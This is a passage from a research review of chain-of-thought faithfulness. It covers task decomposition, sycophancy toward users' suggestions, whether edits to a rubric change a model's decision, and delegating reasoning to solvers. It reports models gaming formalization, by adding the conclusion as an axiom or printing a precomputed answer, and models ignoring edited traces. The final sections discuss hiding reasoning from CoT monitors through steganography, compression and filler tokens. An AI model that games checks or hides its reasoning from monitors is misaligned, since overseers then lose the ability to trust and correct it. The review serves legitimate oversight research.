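| Truncation score (higher means the answer needed more of the reasoning) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggested a wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

The subquestion format by itself made the model more vulnerable to the suggestion than an ordinary chain of thought did. When the model answered each subquestion in a separate context, the loss was less than a third as large. The model lost 16.6 points when it saw worked examples but wrote no reasoning, so writing steps with the suggestion in its context was worse than writing none.

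The researchers treat this loss as evidence of unfaithfulness because none of the reasoning they read mentioned the suggestion. A smaller loss means the suggestion changed fewer answers without being mentioned, but it doesn't measure other influences.

Answering subquestions in separate contexts made little difference to another bias. When the right answer to every worked example was A, accuracy on questions with other answers fell by 1.2 points with CoT and 2.8 with CoT decomposition. It rose by 2.1 points with factored decomposition, probably because of noise. When the model answered without reasoning, accuracy fell by 7.1 points.

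Radhakrishnan and colleagues rank CoT decomposition as more faithful than CoT overall, but that ranking depends on giving each kind of test equal weight. A developer who mainly worries about users steering the model would rank CoT decomposition last.

Factored decomposition also becomes the most accurate method in the suggested-answer test. Subtracting each method's loss from its ordinary score leaves about 73 per cent for factored decomposition, 65 for CoT and 57 for CoT decomposition. Factored decomposition is 4.2 points behind CoT when the user doesn't suggest a wrong answer and 7.9 points ahead when the user does. On these figures, it would be more accurate than CoT overall only if users suggested a wrong answer to more than about a third of the questions, since 4.2 / (4.2 + 7.9) ≈ 0.35.

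### The effects of format and restricted information

The differences between neighbouring columns of the results give a rough estimate of each effect:

| | Changing the format (CoT to CoT decomposition) | Separating the contexts (CoT decomposition to factored) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −0.4 points | −3.8 points |
| Answers changed by corrupted reasoning | +19.1 points | +4.9 points |
| Truncation score | +0.9 | +8.8 |
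| Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion | +7.8 points | −19.9 points |

The format accounts for about four-fifths of the total rise in sensitivity to corrupted reasoning, perhaps because a model can ignore a sentence in a paragraph more easily than an answer to a direct question. That could also explain why the format made wrong suggestions more damaging. If a suggestion has already distorted the subanswers, a model that relies on them more will repeat the distortion more often.

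The scores in the second column, however, reflect a difference in prompts as well as isolation. The recomposition prompt describes the subanswers as "carefully selected for their correctness and accuracy" and instructs the model to defer to them. The prompts for the other two methods ask only for the most likely answer based on the text above. The instruction to defer probably raised the corruption and truncation scores for factored decomposition, and it may have helped the model resist the user's suggestion. Adding the same instruction to CoT decomposition would show how much of the difference it explains.

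Even with that instruction, many corrupted subanswers did not change the final answer. The researchers judged that more than two-thirds of the corrupted samples contained errors that should almost certainly have changed it. It changed in about a third of the corrupted samples, which is at most about half of those where it should have.

One example shows how a model can recover from an error without ignoring its subanswers. The question was how to describe the heat level at which a shoe changes form, and the correct answer was its melting range. The researchers planted a subanswer that ruled this out. With every option now excluded, the model generated a further subquestion in the decomposition call that listed them all again. In a separate context, it answered "The melting range, or none of these", and the final answer stayed correct.

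Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, provide clearer evidence that telling a model to disregard information is not enough, and that the information has to be removed. They gave GPT-4.1 and a small Qwen model 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with the person's race and gender either stated or removed. For each answer, they measured how much the log odds of "yes" against "no" differed from the model's log odds without those details.

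GPT-4.1's decisions differed by an average of 3.85 from those it made without seeing the person's race and gender. This gap rose to 9.24 when researchers asked the model to estimate what it would have decided without that information. When they instead put a redacted description into the same conversation and told the model to consider only that, they removed any measurable preference for particular groups, but the gap was still 7.25, larger than with no intervention. The gap fell below 3.85 only when the model received the answer of a copy that had read the redacted description in a fresh context.

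### Where the suggestion can still get in

The model sees the user's remark when it writes the subquestions in the decomposition call, so they may carry hints of it. Christian and Mazor let their models write the requests to the fresh copy. When GPT-4.1 was instructed to ignore race and gender, its requests never stated either one, but a third of them contained "he" or "she". Radhakrishnan and colleagues' prompt creates a similar risk by requiring subquestions to quote passages in full, since a quoted passage may include the user's opinion. Removing the words "I think" would not make that opinion harmless, because models often shift towards an answer asserted in their context whether or not the text presents it as the user's belief, according to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026).

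The same thing can happen without any input from the user. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) studied models that split web searches among copies of themselves. One model, which had to find the release year of a book called *The Calamity Club*, assumed that it was a film. It included this mistake in the subquestion, asking its copy for "the most notable film or short film" with that title.

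The final call can also overrule the subanswers. In another of Stojanovska and colleagues' searches, a copy correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the coordinating model put the date at 2022 and rejected the answer. Christian and Mazor found that such overruling can favour the user. They gave their models disputes between the user and someone else, along with the verdict of a copy that had not been told which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 accepted 83 per cent of verdicts for the user and 76 per cent of those against. Christian and Mazor call this knowing sycophancy, since the model had the unbiased verdict in front of it. The figures show a bias, but they can't establish what the model "knew". A reviewer can see each reversal in the log, which is an advantage over a chain of thought where the bias has already shaped the steps.

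Sometimes the subanswers don't determine the final answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues asked a model when people should watch out for vampires. It could answer that vampires aren't real, or it could choose at night, in dark places, or during the full moon. The subanswers stated that vampires do not exist, that they are active at night, that the moon's phase affects them, and that people should watch out during a new moon. The model chose dark places. The subanswers support at least two other options more directly, and nothing in the record shows why the model didn't choose one of those. The researchers would have liked the model to discuss which of the supported answers was correct.

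A subquestion can also omit information by accident, so a test may overstate the benefit of isolation. In a separate set of questions on philosophy, politics and language technology, users' introductions revealed their opinions. An unbiased model would have disagreed with them half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7 per cent of its answers under factored decomposition, 4.7 per cent under CoT and 5.2 per cent under CoT decomposition. Radhakrishnan and colleagues do not count the higher rate under factored decomposition as a gain in faithfulness. The model openly reasoned about the users' views, and it probably agreed less often under factored decomposition because its subquestions did not let it infer those views.

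### Selection-Inference

*Selection-Inference* (Creswell, Shanahan and Higgins, 2022) had already introduced a stricter method, in which the model call that produces the answer does not receive the question. It works on problems that come with all the necessary facts, usually mixed with irrelevant ones. Each round has two calls. The selection call receives the facts and the question, and picks a few facts. The inference call receives only those facts and derives a new one, which is added to the full set for the next round. After a fixed number of rounds, the last inference is the answer.

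In one problem, the question is what colour Greg is. The selection call picks the facts that Brian is a lion and that Brian is white, and the inference call concludes that lions are often white. In the next round, the selection call picks this rule and the fact that Greg is a lion, and the inference call concludes that Greg is white. The inference call is not given the question, so the question can affect the answer only through the selected facts.

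Creswell and colleagues found that a model often invented facts when it wrote its selection freely. They therefore had the model score each available fact and chose the one with the highest score. *Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models* (2022), a follow-up, also limits selections to statements from the context.

For the question about the Sydney Opera House, the last inference call might receive the years 2008 and 2000 and conclude that Utzon died after the Games. A developer would still need to convert that conclusion into "No", which an ordinary program could do. The user's remark could not influence the comparison, but it could affect which facts are selected, since the selection call receives the question. If the context described both a white lion and a green one, the selected lion would determine Greg's colour. A reviewer could see which lion was selected but not why. The inference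 call can also draw on what the model learned in training, so it may add something that the selected facts don't contain.

On ten sets of logic problems, Selection-Inference averaged 58.75 per cent with a seven-billion-parameter model. The same model scored 41.32 per cent with a chain of thought, and a model 40 times larger scored 44.03 per cent. Isolation raised accuracy here because each inference needed only a few facts, and earlier tests in the paper showed that irrelevant facts made these models less accurate. The method is much less useful for open questions, because someone has to supply every fact in advance and decide how many rounds to run.

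### What isolation costs

In Radhakrishnan and colleagues' study, factored decomposition scored 4.2 points below CoT. Some subquestions made no sense without the original question. When an answering call could not respond, the decomposition call sometimes repeated the subquestion instead of rewording it. The two single-context methods avoided this problem because the missing information was still in the context.

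Newer models write better subquestions, but answering each one in its own context can still lower accuracy. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, prepared and checked correct subquestions for 1,433 factual questions, so poor planning could not affect the results. Nine models answered each question directly, then answered the subquestions in a single call and then in separate calls. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need several facts, GPT-5.1 scored 53.9 per cent directly, 54.3 per cent in a single call and 46.1 per cent in separate calls.

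Averaged across all six question sets, GPT-5.1 scored 3.9 points lower with separate calls than with a single call, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 3.7 points lower, close to the 3.8-point drop in the 2023 experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost only 0.3 points, and Qwen2.5-72B gained about one. The single-call prompt included worked examples, which may explain part of the difference. But a strong model probably also uses the rest of the question when answering a subquestion. If a subquestion asks where someone with a common name was born, the other clues can help identify the person, and an isolated call doesn't include them.

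Madhwal and colleagues suggest using the methods together as a check, because a model's direct answer is more likely to be wrong when it differs from the one the model reaches through subquestions. On MuSiQue, comparing GPT-5.1's direct answers with those from separate calls detected errors better than asking the model whether it was sure, with a combined score for precision and recall of 0.64 against 0.38. The comparison misses mistakes that the model makes both ways, and across the models tested it used nearly six times as many tokens as a direct answer.

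Even when a task splits cleanly, accuracy can drop if calls have to pass information to each other. Stojanovska and colleagues used lists of independent lookups, such as the release years of five books, to compare one agent that did all the searches with a coordinator that had to delegate them. Across 32 combinations of model, topic and period, delegation did worse in 21, better in 10 and equally well in one. Both approaches averaged 77 per cent accuracy on facts that predated the models' training cutoffs, but on more recent facts the single agent averaged 75 per cent and delegation 66 per cent. In one case, a copy doing a delegated search could not open a World Bank page and did not report this, so the coordinator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason.

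Other comparisons suggest when separation helps. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), every way of dividing the work among several agents did worse than one agent on a planning task with closely connected steps. Dividing the work improved results by 80.8 per cent on financial analysis, where agents could examine revenue, costs and market factors separately. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), the results favoured a single agent over several when both designs could use the same number of reasoning tokens, but a series of separate calls did better once the researchers masked or corrupted much of the context. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between what a model loses by working in a long context and what it loses by passing information between contexts.

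Checking finished work is well suited to isolation because the checker doesn't need to know how the author reached the result. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023), a model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it and uses the replies to revise the draft. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) uses the version in which the model answers each question without seeing the draft, so it can't simply repeat its original reasoning. *Danus* (2026), a system for mathematical research, gives its proof checker only the submitted proof and the facts it cites. One of its theorems rests on 664 supporting facts, in chains up to 54 deep, so a single false fact early in a chain could undermine many later ones. In the project's experiments, the checker almost never accepted a flawed proof, and human reviewers caught the few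 it did accept.

### Evidence from current models

Nobody appears to have published a study that repeats the 2023 comparison of CoT, CoT decomposition and factored decomposition on models from 2025 or 2026. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) still cites the original experiment when it lists answering subproblems separately as one way to improve faithfulness. Madhwal and colleagues' study has the most similar design, but it measures accuracy and consistency and includes no biasing suggestions.

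At least one of the 2023 results may no longer hold. Radhakrishnan and colleagues' model lost more accuracy to a wrong suggestion when it wrote a chain of thought than when it answered directly. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), newer models generally followed suggestions less often when they reasoned in writing, although the reasoning sometimes led them to follow a suggestion they otherwise would not have. If a chain of thought now makes models somewhat less likely to follow a user's suggestion, answering subquestions in separate contexts may help less than the 2023 figures imply.

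## Whether editing a rubric or checklist changes the decision

In factored decomposition, the final call can produce an answer that contradicts the subanswers it receives. Developers face the same problem with schema-guided reasoning, in which a model fills in a rubric before it grades an essay, for example, or a checklist of symptoms before it suggests a diagnosis. Software can enforce the format by blocking any token that would break the template, so a reviewer always finds the same fields in the same places.

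A rubric or checklist is meant to let people correct a model's decision as well as inspect it. A doctor who sees that the model ticked "fever" for a patient without one can untick it and expect the model to reconsider the diagnosis. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) proposes that every score be traceable to explicit rubric criteria, with the instructor responsible for the final grade. The instructor can exercise that responsibility through the rubric only if changing an entry changes the grade.

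Models do not always act on what they write. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares model judges with experts who graded students' mathematics. In two of its cases, the model named the student's key error and still gave too high a score.

### A test in which each edit has one right result

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's decision changes to match when someone edits the structure that precedes it, such as a rubric or checklist. In all four of its tasks, a fixed rule turns the completed structure into a decision, so each edit implies exactly one new decision. This makes the results easier to interpret than those from editing free-form reasoning.

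| Task | What the model fills in | What it decides | What the researchers edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Six to eight true-or-false items about a student's chemistry answer | The grade | One or more items |
| AVeriTeC | Answers to between one and seven yes-or-no questions about a claim | Whether the claim is supported or refuted | The answers |
| TabFact | A query that checks a statement against a table | Whether the statement is true | A column or a comparison in the query |
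| CRUXEval | The values of the variables at each step of a short Python program | The program's output | One value |

The model first fills in the structure and makes a decision. The researchers then edit the structure, place it at the start of the model's response, and have the model write only the decision, with the original input still in context. They replace a wrong structure with the right one, which they call a correction. If the structure was already right, they introduce an error that should change the decision, which they call a counterfactual edit.

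In one RiceChem case, a student explained why each further electron is harder to remove from a silicon atom. The model marked seven of the eight items true and gave a grade of 7. The researchers changed one of those seven to false, and the model lowered the grade to 6, as it should have.

Let m̂ᵢ be the structure that the model writes for case i, ŷᵢ its decision, and C the rule that turns a structure into a decision. An asterisk marks the edited structure and the decision that the model gives after the edit. The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 if it does not. Over N cases, consistency before the edit is:

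F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m̂ᵢ) = ŷᵢ]

Consistency both before and after the edit is:

F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m̂ᵢ) = ŷᵢ and C(m\*ᵢ) = ŷ\*ᵢ]

The difference between the two is the share of cases in which the decision matched the model's own structure but not the edited one.

Suppose a teacher has a model fill in a weighted rubric for an essay. The model marks "the evidence is relevant" as true, but the teacher notices that the evidence concerns the wrong century and changes the entry to false.

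| Item | Points | Model's entry | After the teacher's edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear thesis | 3 | True | True |
| Relevant evidence | 4 | True | False |
| Answers an objection | 2 | True | True |
| Complete references | 1 | False | False |
| **Score the entries imply** | | **9** | **5** |
| **Score the model gives** | | **9** | **9** |

The score should fall to 5, but the model still gives 9, so this essay counts towards F_ID but not F_Strong. Without the teacher's edit, nothing would have looked wrong, because the original entries add up to 9. If the model's first score matched its own entries for 80 of 100 essays, and its score after the edit matched the edited entries for 60 of those 80, F_ID would be 0.80, F_Strong 0.60 and the gap 20 percentage points.

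### How often the decision followed

Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models with between 1.7 and 235 billion parameters. Averaging their published scores for all 12 gives these results:

| Task | Consistent before the edit | Consistent before and after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% | 46% | 18 points |
| AVeriTeC | 70% | 46% | 24 points |
| TabFact | 29% | 22% | 7 points |
| CRUXEval | 46% | 23% | 24 points |

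Somov and colleagues put the average gap at about 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks. Their averages appear to leave out the largest model, which accounts for the small difference. On TabFact, the models' verdicts matched their own queries in only 29 per cent of cases before any edit. Edits could lower that consistency only a little, so the narrow gap there doesn't show that the models followed edits well.

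The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the largest drop. On the code traces, it was consistent before the edit in 74 per cent of cases, but both before and after the edit in only 16 per cent. The smallest Qwen model fell from 26 to 13 per cent. On RiceChem, where the grade is the number of true items, Qwen3-235B fell only from 83 to 70 per cent.

A capable model might ignore an edited trace because it can work out the answer without it. For example, one small program adds 1 to its input, stores the result as y and returns y times 2. For an input of 3, y is 4 and the output is 8. If a researcher changes y to 7 in the trace, a model that relies on the trace should answer 14. But the program and its input are still in the context, so a model that is good at reading code can compute 8 from them.

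In this case 8 is also the correct output, since 3 plus 1 is not 7. The standard prompt did not warn the models that anyone might alter the trace, so a model that kept its answer may have treated the edit as a mistake. This is not obviously a fault, and some developers might want models to ignore false entries. The counterfactual edits test whether the structure controls the decision, while the corrections are closer to the edits a careful doctor or teacher would make.

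Most models followed corrections less often than counterfactual edits, so an edit was more likely to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. The opposite would be more useful to a reviewer trying to correct mistakes. The gap between corrections and counterfactual edits was clearest on RiceChem and TabFact and weakest on AVeriTeC.

However, the corrections and counterfactual edits did not apply to the same cases. The researchers corrected cases where the model had filled in the structure wrongly, and these were probably harder. A correction may also change more entries. In one RiceChem example, the researchers had to change two entries, which left two items true, and the model correctly lowered its grade from 6 to 2. The paper treats the original checklist as supporting the 6, but only four of its items were true, so the model's first grade was already inconsistent with its own checklist.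 Some of the difference between the two kinds of edit may therefore come from harder cases rather than a tendency to ignore corrections.

### Computing the decision outside the model

If the rule is fixed, a tool can apply it instead of the model. Somov and colleagues had eight of the models send the completed structure to a tool that calculated the decision. For the essay, the model would send the list True, False, True, False, and the tool would return 5. The researchers then checked whether the model sent the edited entries or its original ones.

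In most combinations of model and task, the remaining gap was below 3 percentage points. The main exceptions were small models that had trouble writing the tool call. On RiceChem, the gap was still 26 points for the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 18 for the three-billion-parameter Falcon 3. The size of the improvement is less certain than the remaining gap, because some starting gaps in this comparison differ from those in the main results. For example, Qwen3-8B's starting gap on AVeriTeC is 63 points in one set of results and 41 in the other.

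The tool made decisions follow from the entries, but average accuracy stayed almost the same on RiceChem and fell from 59 to 50 per cent on AVeriTeC, from 40 to 30 per cent on CRUXEval and from 49 to 28 per cent on TabFact. Without the tool, a model could write a faulty query and still get the verdict right by reading the table, but with it the faulty query determines the verdict. A developer who adds a tool therefore loses some right answers that the model reached without using its own work, but a reviewer can then correct the verdict by correcting the query.

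The software has to make sure the tool runs. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, describes models that reported a conclusion as if a solver had produced it, without executing the code. When the researchers ran the solver, it gave a different result. A developer can avoid this by having ordinary code read the entries and issue the decision, so that the model cannot report one itself. *SoK* (2026) proposes this arrangement for grading written answers in law. A model judges each rubric item, the examiner decides how many points each grade requires, and code adds up the points and uses those thresholds to assign the grade.

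### Instructions and training

Some applications need the model to write the final decision, perhaps because nobody can write the rule as code. Somov and colleagues tried two stronger prompts for such cases. In one, they explained that someone might have altered the structure and that the model should still prioritize it over the original input. In the other, they called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even against common sense.

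They concluded that stronger instructions gave limited and inconsistent improvements. With the strongest prompt, Qwen3-8B's score for consistency before and after the edit rose from 52 to 63 per cent on RiceChem but fell from 31 to 21 per cent on AVeriTeC. The full results include some larger gains on AVeriTeC, where Qwen3-32B rose from 50 to 76 per cent and Llama-3.1-70B from 59 to 75. Qwen3-235B stayed at about 15 per cent on the code traces whatever the prompt, so a prompt that works for one model and task may do nothing for another.

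The researchers also trained two eight-billion-parameter models with direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses and makes the model more likely to give the preferred one. In each pair, the preferred response followed the edited structure and the other repeated the old decision. For Qwen3-8B, the results were:

| Task | Consistent before the edit | Consistent before and after | Gap |
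|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 63% → 86% | 52% → 73% | 11 → 13 points |
| AVeriTeC | 72% → 93% | 31% → 29% | 41 → 64 points |
| TabFact | 28% → 33% | 19% → 26% | 9 → 7 points |
| CRUXEval | 55% → 60% | 30% → 37% | 25 → 23 points |

Training raised the combined score on three tasks, but the gap hardly narrowed on any of them. On RiceChem, much of the gain came from the model's grades matching its own unedited rubric more often. On AVeriTeC, accuracy rose from 63 to 92 per cent, but the model became no better at following edits. A developer who looked only at accuracy, or at agreement between checklist and verdict, would have thought the training had worked.

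Llama-3.1-8B gained one to three points on three tasks and 12 points on CRUXEval, where it rose from 22 to 34 per cent. The CRUXEval gain may not be reliable, because the 34 per cent score had a standard deviation of 14 points across three training runs. The researchers attribute that variation mainly to formatting failures.

### Difficulty with the rule, or bypass

Somov and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. A model may use the edited structure but apply the rule incorrectly, for instance by miscounting the true items, or it may ignore the structure and decide from the original input. They attribute most of the gap to difficulty applying the rule, because the gap nearly disappeared when a tool did the calculation. For the code traces, they favour the explanation that the model ignores the edited structure.

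The tool experiment alone cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the gap would shrink under either one. A tool does the calculation for the model, but it also prevents the model from deciding from the input.

The differences between tasks are more informative. On RiceChem, the largest models had relatively small gaps, as one would expect if the problem were counting. On the code traces, Qwen3-235B gave the output that matched its own trace 74 per cent of the time, but after the trace was edited, its output matched only 17 per cent of the time. The calculation was of much the same kind in both cases, so difficulty cannot explain the drop, and the model more likely bypassed the trace.

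The AVeriTeC results are harder to interpret. The models judged the claims with an average accuracy of 82 per cent without a checklist, so they could easily have bypassed it. But the instructions told them to base the verdict on the checklist without saying how to combine the answers. If two answers are "yes" and one is "no", a reader could reasonably call the claim either supported or refuted. The worked examples in the prompt may have suggested a rule, but a model that considered every entry and combined them differently would still count as unfaithful.

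Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, tested how well models apply a rule for comparing two responses they cannot read. The models received only a list of which response was better on each of five criteria. The prompt stated the rule in full: a response wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and if each response is better on at least one criterion, the model must report that the comparison is undetermined.

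With reasoning switched off or unavailable, six open models handled every clear win and every tie correctly. But in the 1,345 conflicts, where each response won on some criteria, they named a winner 9 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the model. In 577 of these cases, the model chose the same response after the researchers swapped the order, and it was always the one that won on more criteria, even though the prompt expressly forbade deciding by majority.

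These models misapplied an explicit rule. They could not have bypassed the entries, because they had no other information about the responses. In a separate test of three models with reasoning switched on, Pan and colleagues found only 2 violations in 9,720 judgements of conflicts.

Somov and colleagues switched off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode to make the comparison with other model families fair. With reasoning on, the models would probably make fewer mistakes in applying a rule, but they would also have more room to solve the original problem again, which could increase bypass on tasks such as the code traces. The published gaps are therefore poor estimates for current reasoning models and could be too large or too small.

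### Handing the reasoning to a solver

Most questions do not come with a rubric and a scoring rule. Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues proposed a more general form of delegation in *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). The model translates the question into a program, and a conventional solver runs it to get the answer.

The program for the question about The Shins and Paramore could store the years 1996 and 2004 and test whether the first is smaller. Changing 1996 to 2010 would then have to change the output from "Yes" to "No", because the solver never receives the question and computes its answer from the program alone.

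In Somov and colleagues' tasks, people fixed the rule in advance and the model supplied only the entries. A reviewer has more to check in Lyu and colleagues' method, because the model also writes the rule. *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses a similar method for logic problems, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model formulates the problem correctly.

A program can also contain an answer that the model worked out beforehand. A program that only prints "Yes" would run without error and give the right answer about the two bands, but nobody could correct it by changing a date. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, looked for this in 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models at scheduling, planning and logic problems. The models were told to leave the solving to the program, but in 85 per cent of the attempts they tried out or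 ruled out possible solutions in their reasoning text.

This was usually just wasted effort, because the program then solved the problem independently. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9 per cent, took something from the model's own solution. Of these, 47 printed the model's answer, 88 included some of its decisions, and 28 searched in an order that would lead to its answer. When the model's answer was wrong, all 19 programs that printed it were wrong too, while 32 per cent of the 84 independent programs found a correct solution. When the model's answer was right, the printed answers passed every check of the output, so a reviewer has to read the program to tell whether it solved the problem or only printed the answer.

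Amonkar and colleagues replaced the names, times and places in two kinds of scheduling problem with placeholders such as "Person1" and "T1", and gave the program the real values only when it ran. This reduced the amount of text devoted to solving by 97 per cent with no loss of accuracy, while warnings in the prompt had reduced it by at most 32 per cent on the same problems. The method requires problems whose values can be cleanly separated from their structure. Like factored decomposition, it withholds the information a model would need to take the shortcut.

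A mistranslation is harder to catch. In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 translate English logic problems into Lean, a language whose proofs software can check. Lean can check that a conclusion follows from the stated axioms, but not that the axioms mean the same as the English premises. In one problem, DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores and proved a false conclusion.

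Kim and colleagues found no evidence that the models systematically exploited this weakness when they wrote the translation and the proof together. The models usually reported failure when they could not prove something. More problems appeared when one call wrote the axioms and a second was supposed to prove the conclusion without altering them. GPT-5 added axioms in the second call 107 times in 909 runs, often after a failed proof. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. A program can find such additions by comparing the outputs of the two calls. DeepSeek-R1 almost never added axioms. Its errors were in the original translation, and comparing the outputs does not reveal them.

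### Why the model filled in the entries as it did

A tool or solver guarantees that the decision follows from the entries, but the entries may not show why the model chose them. A user's remark can lead a model to write a founding date that fits it. Similarly, a teacher's remark that the student is excellent might lead the model to mark the essay's evidence as relevant. The rubric would show only "True", and code would add the four points.

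Pan and colleagues found a version of this problem even though the models followed the rule accurately throughout. They gave four reasoning models the explicit rule and pairs of responses for which four human raters had agreed that the criteria conflicted. The correct verdict based on the raters' entries was therefore "undetermined". GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of its 45 valid judgements, and the three open models did so in more than half of theirs. The models had judged the criteria differently from the raters. Every one of these verdicts followed from the model's own entries, so a tool applying the same rule to them would have returned the same winners.

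Putting the rule into code forces someone to decide what the rule is. When Pan and colleagues did not specify how to weigh the criteria against each other, GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 176 of 400 conflicts and gave no reason for its weighting in 119 of them. Without a weighting rule, the rubric's entries do not determine the decision, so nobody can say what effect an edit should have.

A reviewer can check the entries only by comparing them with the work they describe. *SoK* adds a step in which code checks the model's quotations. This can catch a quotation the student never wrote, but even a genuine quotation may not be what led the model to award the point. A teacher who suspects that a remark about the student influenced an entry can remove the remark and have the model fill in the rubric several more times.

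## What models can work out unwritten, and how far they can shape what they write

Qwen3-235B often kept its answer after researchers edited its code trace, probably because it could compute the program's output without the trace. A model can bypass its written steps like this only on problems it can solve without them. Korbak and colleagues base much of their case for monitoring chains of thought on the claim that models can't solve hard enough problems without writing out steps. The limit on what a model can solve without writing comes from the way a Transformer computes, and it changed a lot in 2026.

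### Why hard problems push work into the text

A Transformer has a fixed number of layers, L. The activation at each layer and position depends on the previous layer's activations at that position and all earlier ones:

hₗ(i) = fₗ(hₗ₋₁(1), …, hₗ₋₁(i))

Here hₗ(i) is the activation at layer l and position i, and fₗ is the layer's calculation. Information can move only forward through the text and up through the layers, so a result from the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model turns it into a token, which then becomes part of the input.

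The number of layers, L, therefore limits how many calculations a model can do in sequence, each depending on the last, before it writes something. A longer prompt lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but not more in sequence. If the model writes n tokens before its answer, the sequence can grow to (n + 1) × L layers. For example, suppose each step of a calculation uses the previous result and takes five layers. A model with 100 layers can do at most 20 such steps without writing anything. To do 200, it has to write at least nine tokens before its answer.

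This argument applies to long sequences of dependent steps, which some difficult questions don't require. Recalling an obscure fact may take only a few layers. A model may also find a shorter route than the one a person would write down. Following a trail of ten links one at a time takes ten dependent lookups, but a model could work out in parallel where each pair of links leads, then each pair of pairs, and finish in four rounds. So the number of steps in a textbook solution doesn't show how many steps a model needs to write.

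### From something written to something readable

Even when a model has to put some information in the text, a monitor can use that information only if it can understand it. Models usually reason in something close to ordinary language because they learned from human writing, but a private shorthand would serve equally well as memory. Rewarding or penalizing the reasoning text can also change how it reads.

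Some shorthand is already visible in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, examined Astra's raw reasoning and found it more compressed than that of the earlier GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). AISI could generally follow it, though phrases with no clear meaning had become more common. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning became harder to read in the later turns of a long task.

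A model might instead hide its working inside ordinary-looking text, which is called steganography. OpenAI tested this by giving Astra a programming task and a secret mathematics problem, and telling it to put the answer in its code without a monitor noticing. Astra normally needed 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve these problems, so it presumably couldn't solve them without writing out its working. It solved them, but the monitor detected the extra work every time. This supports the necessity argument, although the monitor had been told to look for irrelevant mathematics and could also see Astra's actions.

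OpenAI inferred that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to misbehaviour that needs no chain of thought. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra is hard to monitor*, disagrees, using the example of a revolutionary whose notebook the secret police will read. The revolutionary can't write down the plan, but can still use the notebook for train times and the price of eggs. Similarly, a task may need written reasoning, but none that is incriminating. Bürger and colleagues found the same gap in thyroid diagnoses.

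### The method a model uses and the method it describes

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) compares the unwritten method Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59 with the model's own description of that method. The researchers used a more readable substitute for parts of the model to trace which internal features affected which, and found two parallel paths. One estimated the size of the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they produced 95.

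When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens, as taught in schools. This method is correct and appears often in the training data, but the researchers had traced a different process in the model.

The model gave this description after it had answered, so the description could not have affected the sum. The example is therefore strong evidence against relying on a model's later account of itself, but weaker evidence against relying on steps written before an answer. If Claude had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" and then used the 15, it would really have used the school method for the steps it wrote down, and only the sum of 6 and 9 would have remained unwritten. Every chain of thought leaves out small calculations like this, and as models become able to do more without written steps, they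 can leave out larger ones.

### Tokens that help without meaning anything

Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that replacing a chain of thought with dots gave no improvement over answering directly. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that a model can learn to benefit from dots. They trained small Transformers on artificial problems, such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. With a row of dots before the answer, the models could solve hard versions that they couldn't solve without the dots. Learning to use the dots was difficult and took specially designed training examples.

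Filler dots give the model extra positions at which to calculate in parallel. They don't make the sequence of dependent steps longer, because each dot is the same whatever the model has calculated and so can't carry a result back to the bottom layer. Filler therefore suits problems with many independent possibilities to check.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a set of independent tests, found that adding the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on to the end of the prompt could raise Astra's score when it had to answer without written reasoning. On competition mathematics, the model scored 77.1 per cent without the added numbers. Its score rose by 2.1 percentage points with ten numbers, 9.5 with a hundred and 12.4 with five hundred, and a thousand gave no further gain. The effect varied by task. Five hundred numbers added 3.7 points on GPQA-Diamond, while ten numbers lowered the score on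 a test of strategic scheming by 14.2 points.

The researchers supplied the filler in this experiment, but a model's own irrelevant sentences could serve the same purpose. A passage that looks empty to an observer may therefore still have let the model do extra calculation.

### How much a model can do without writing

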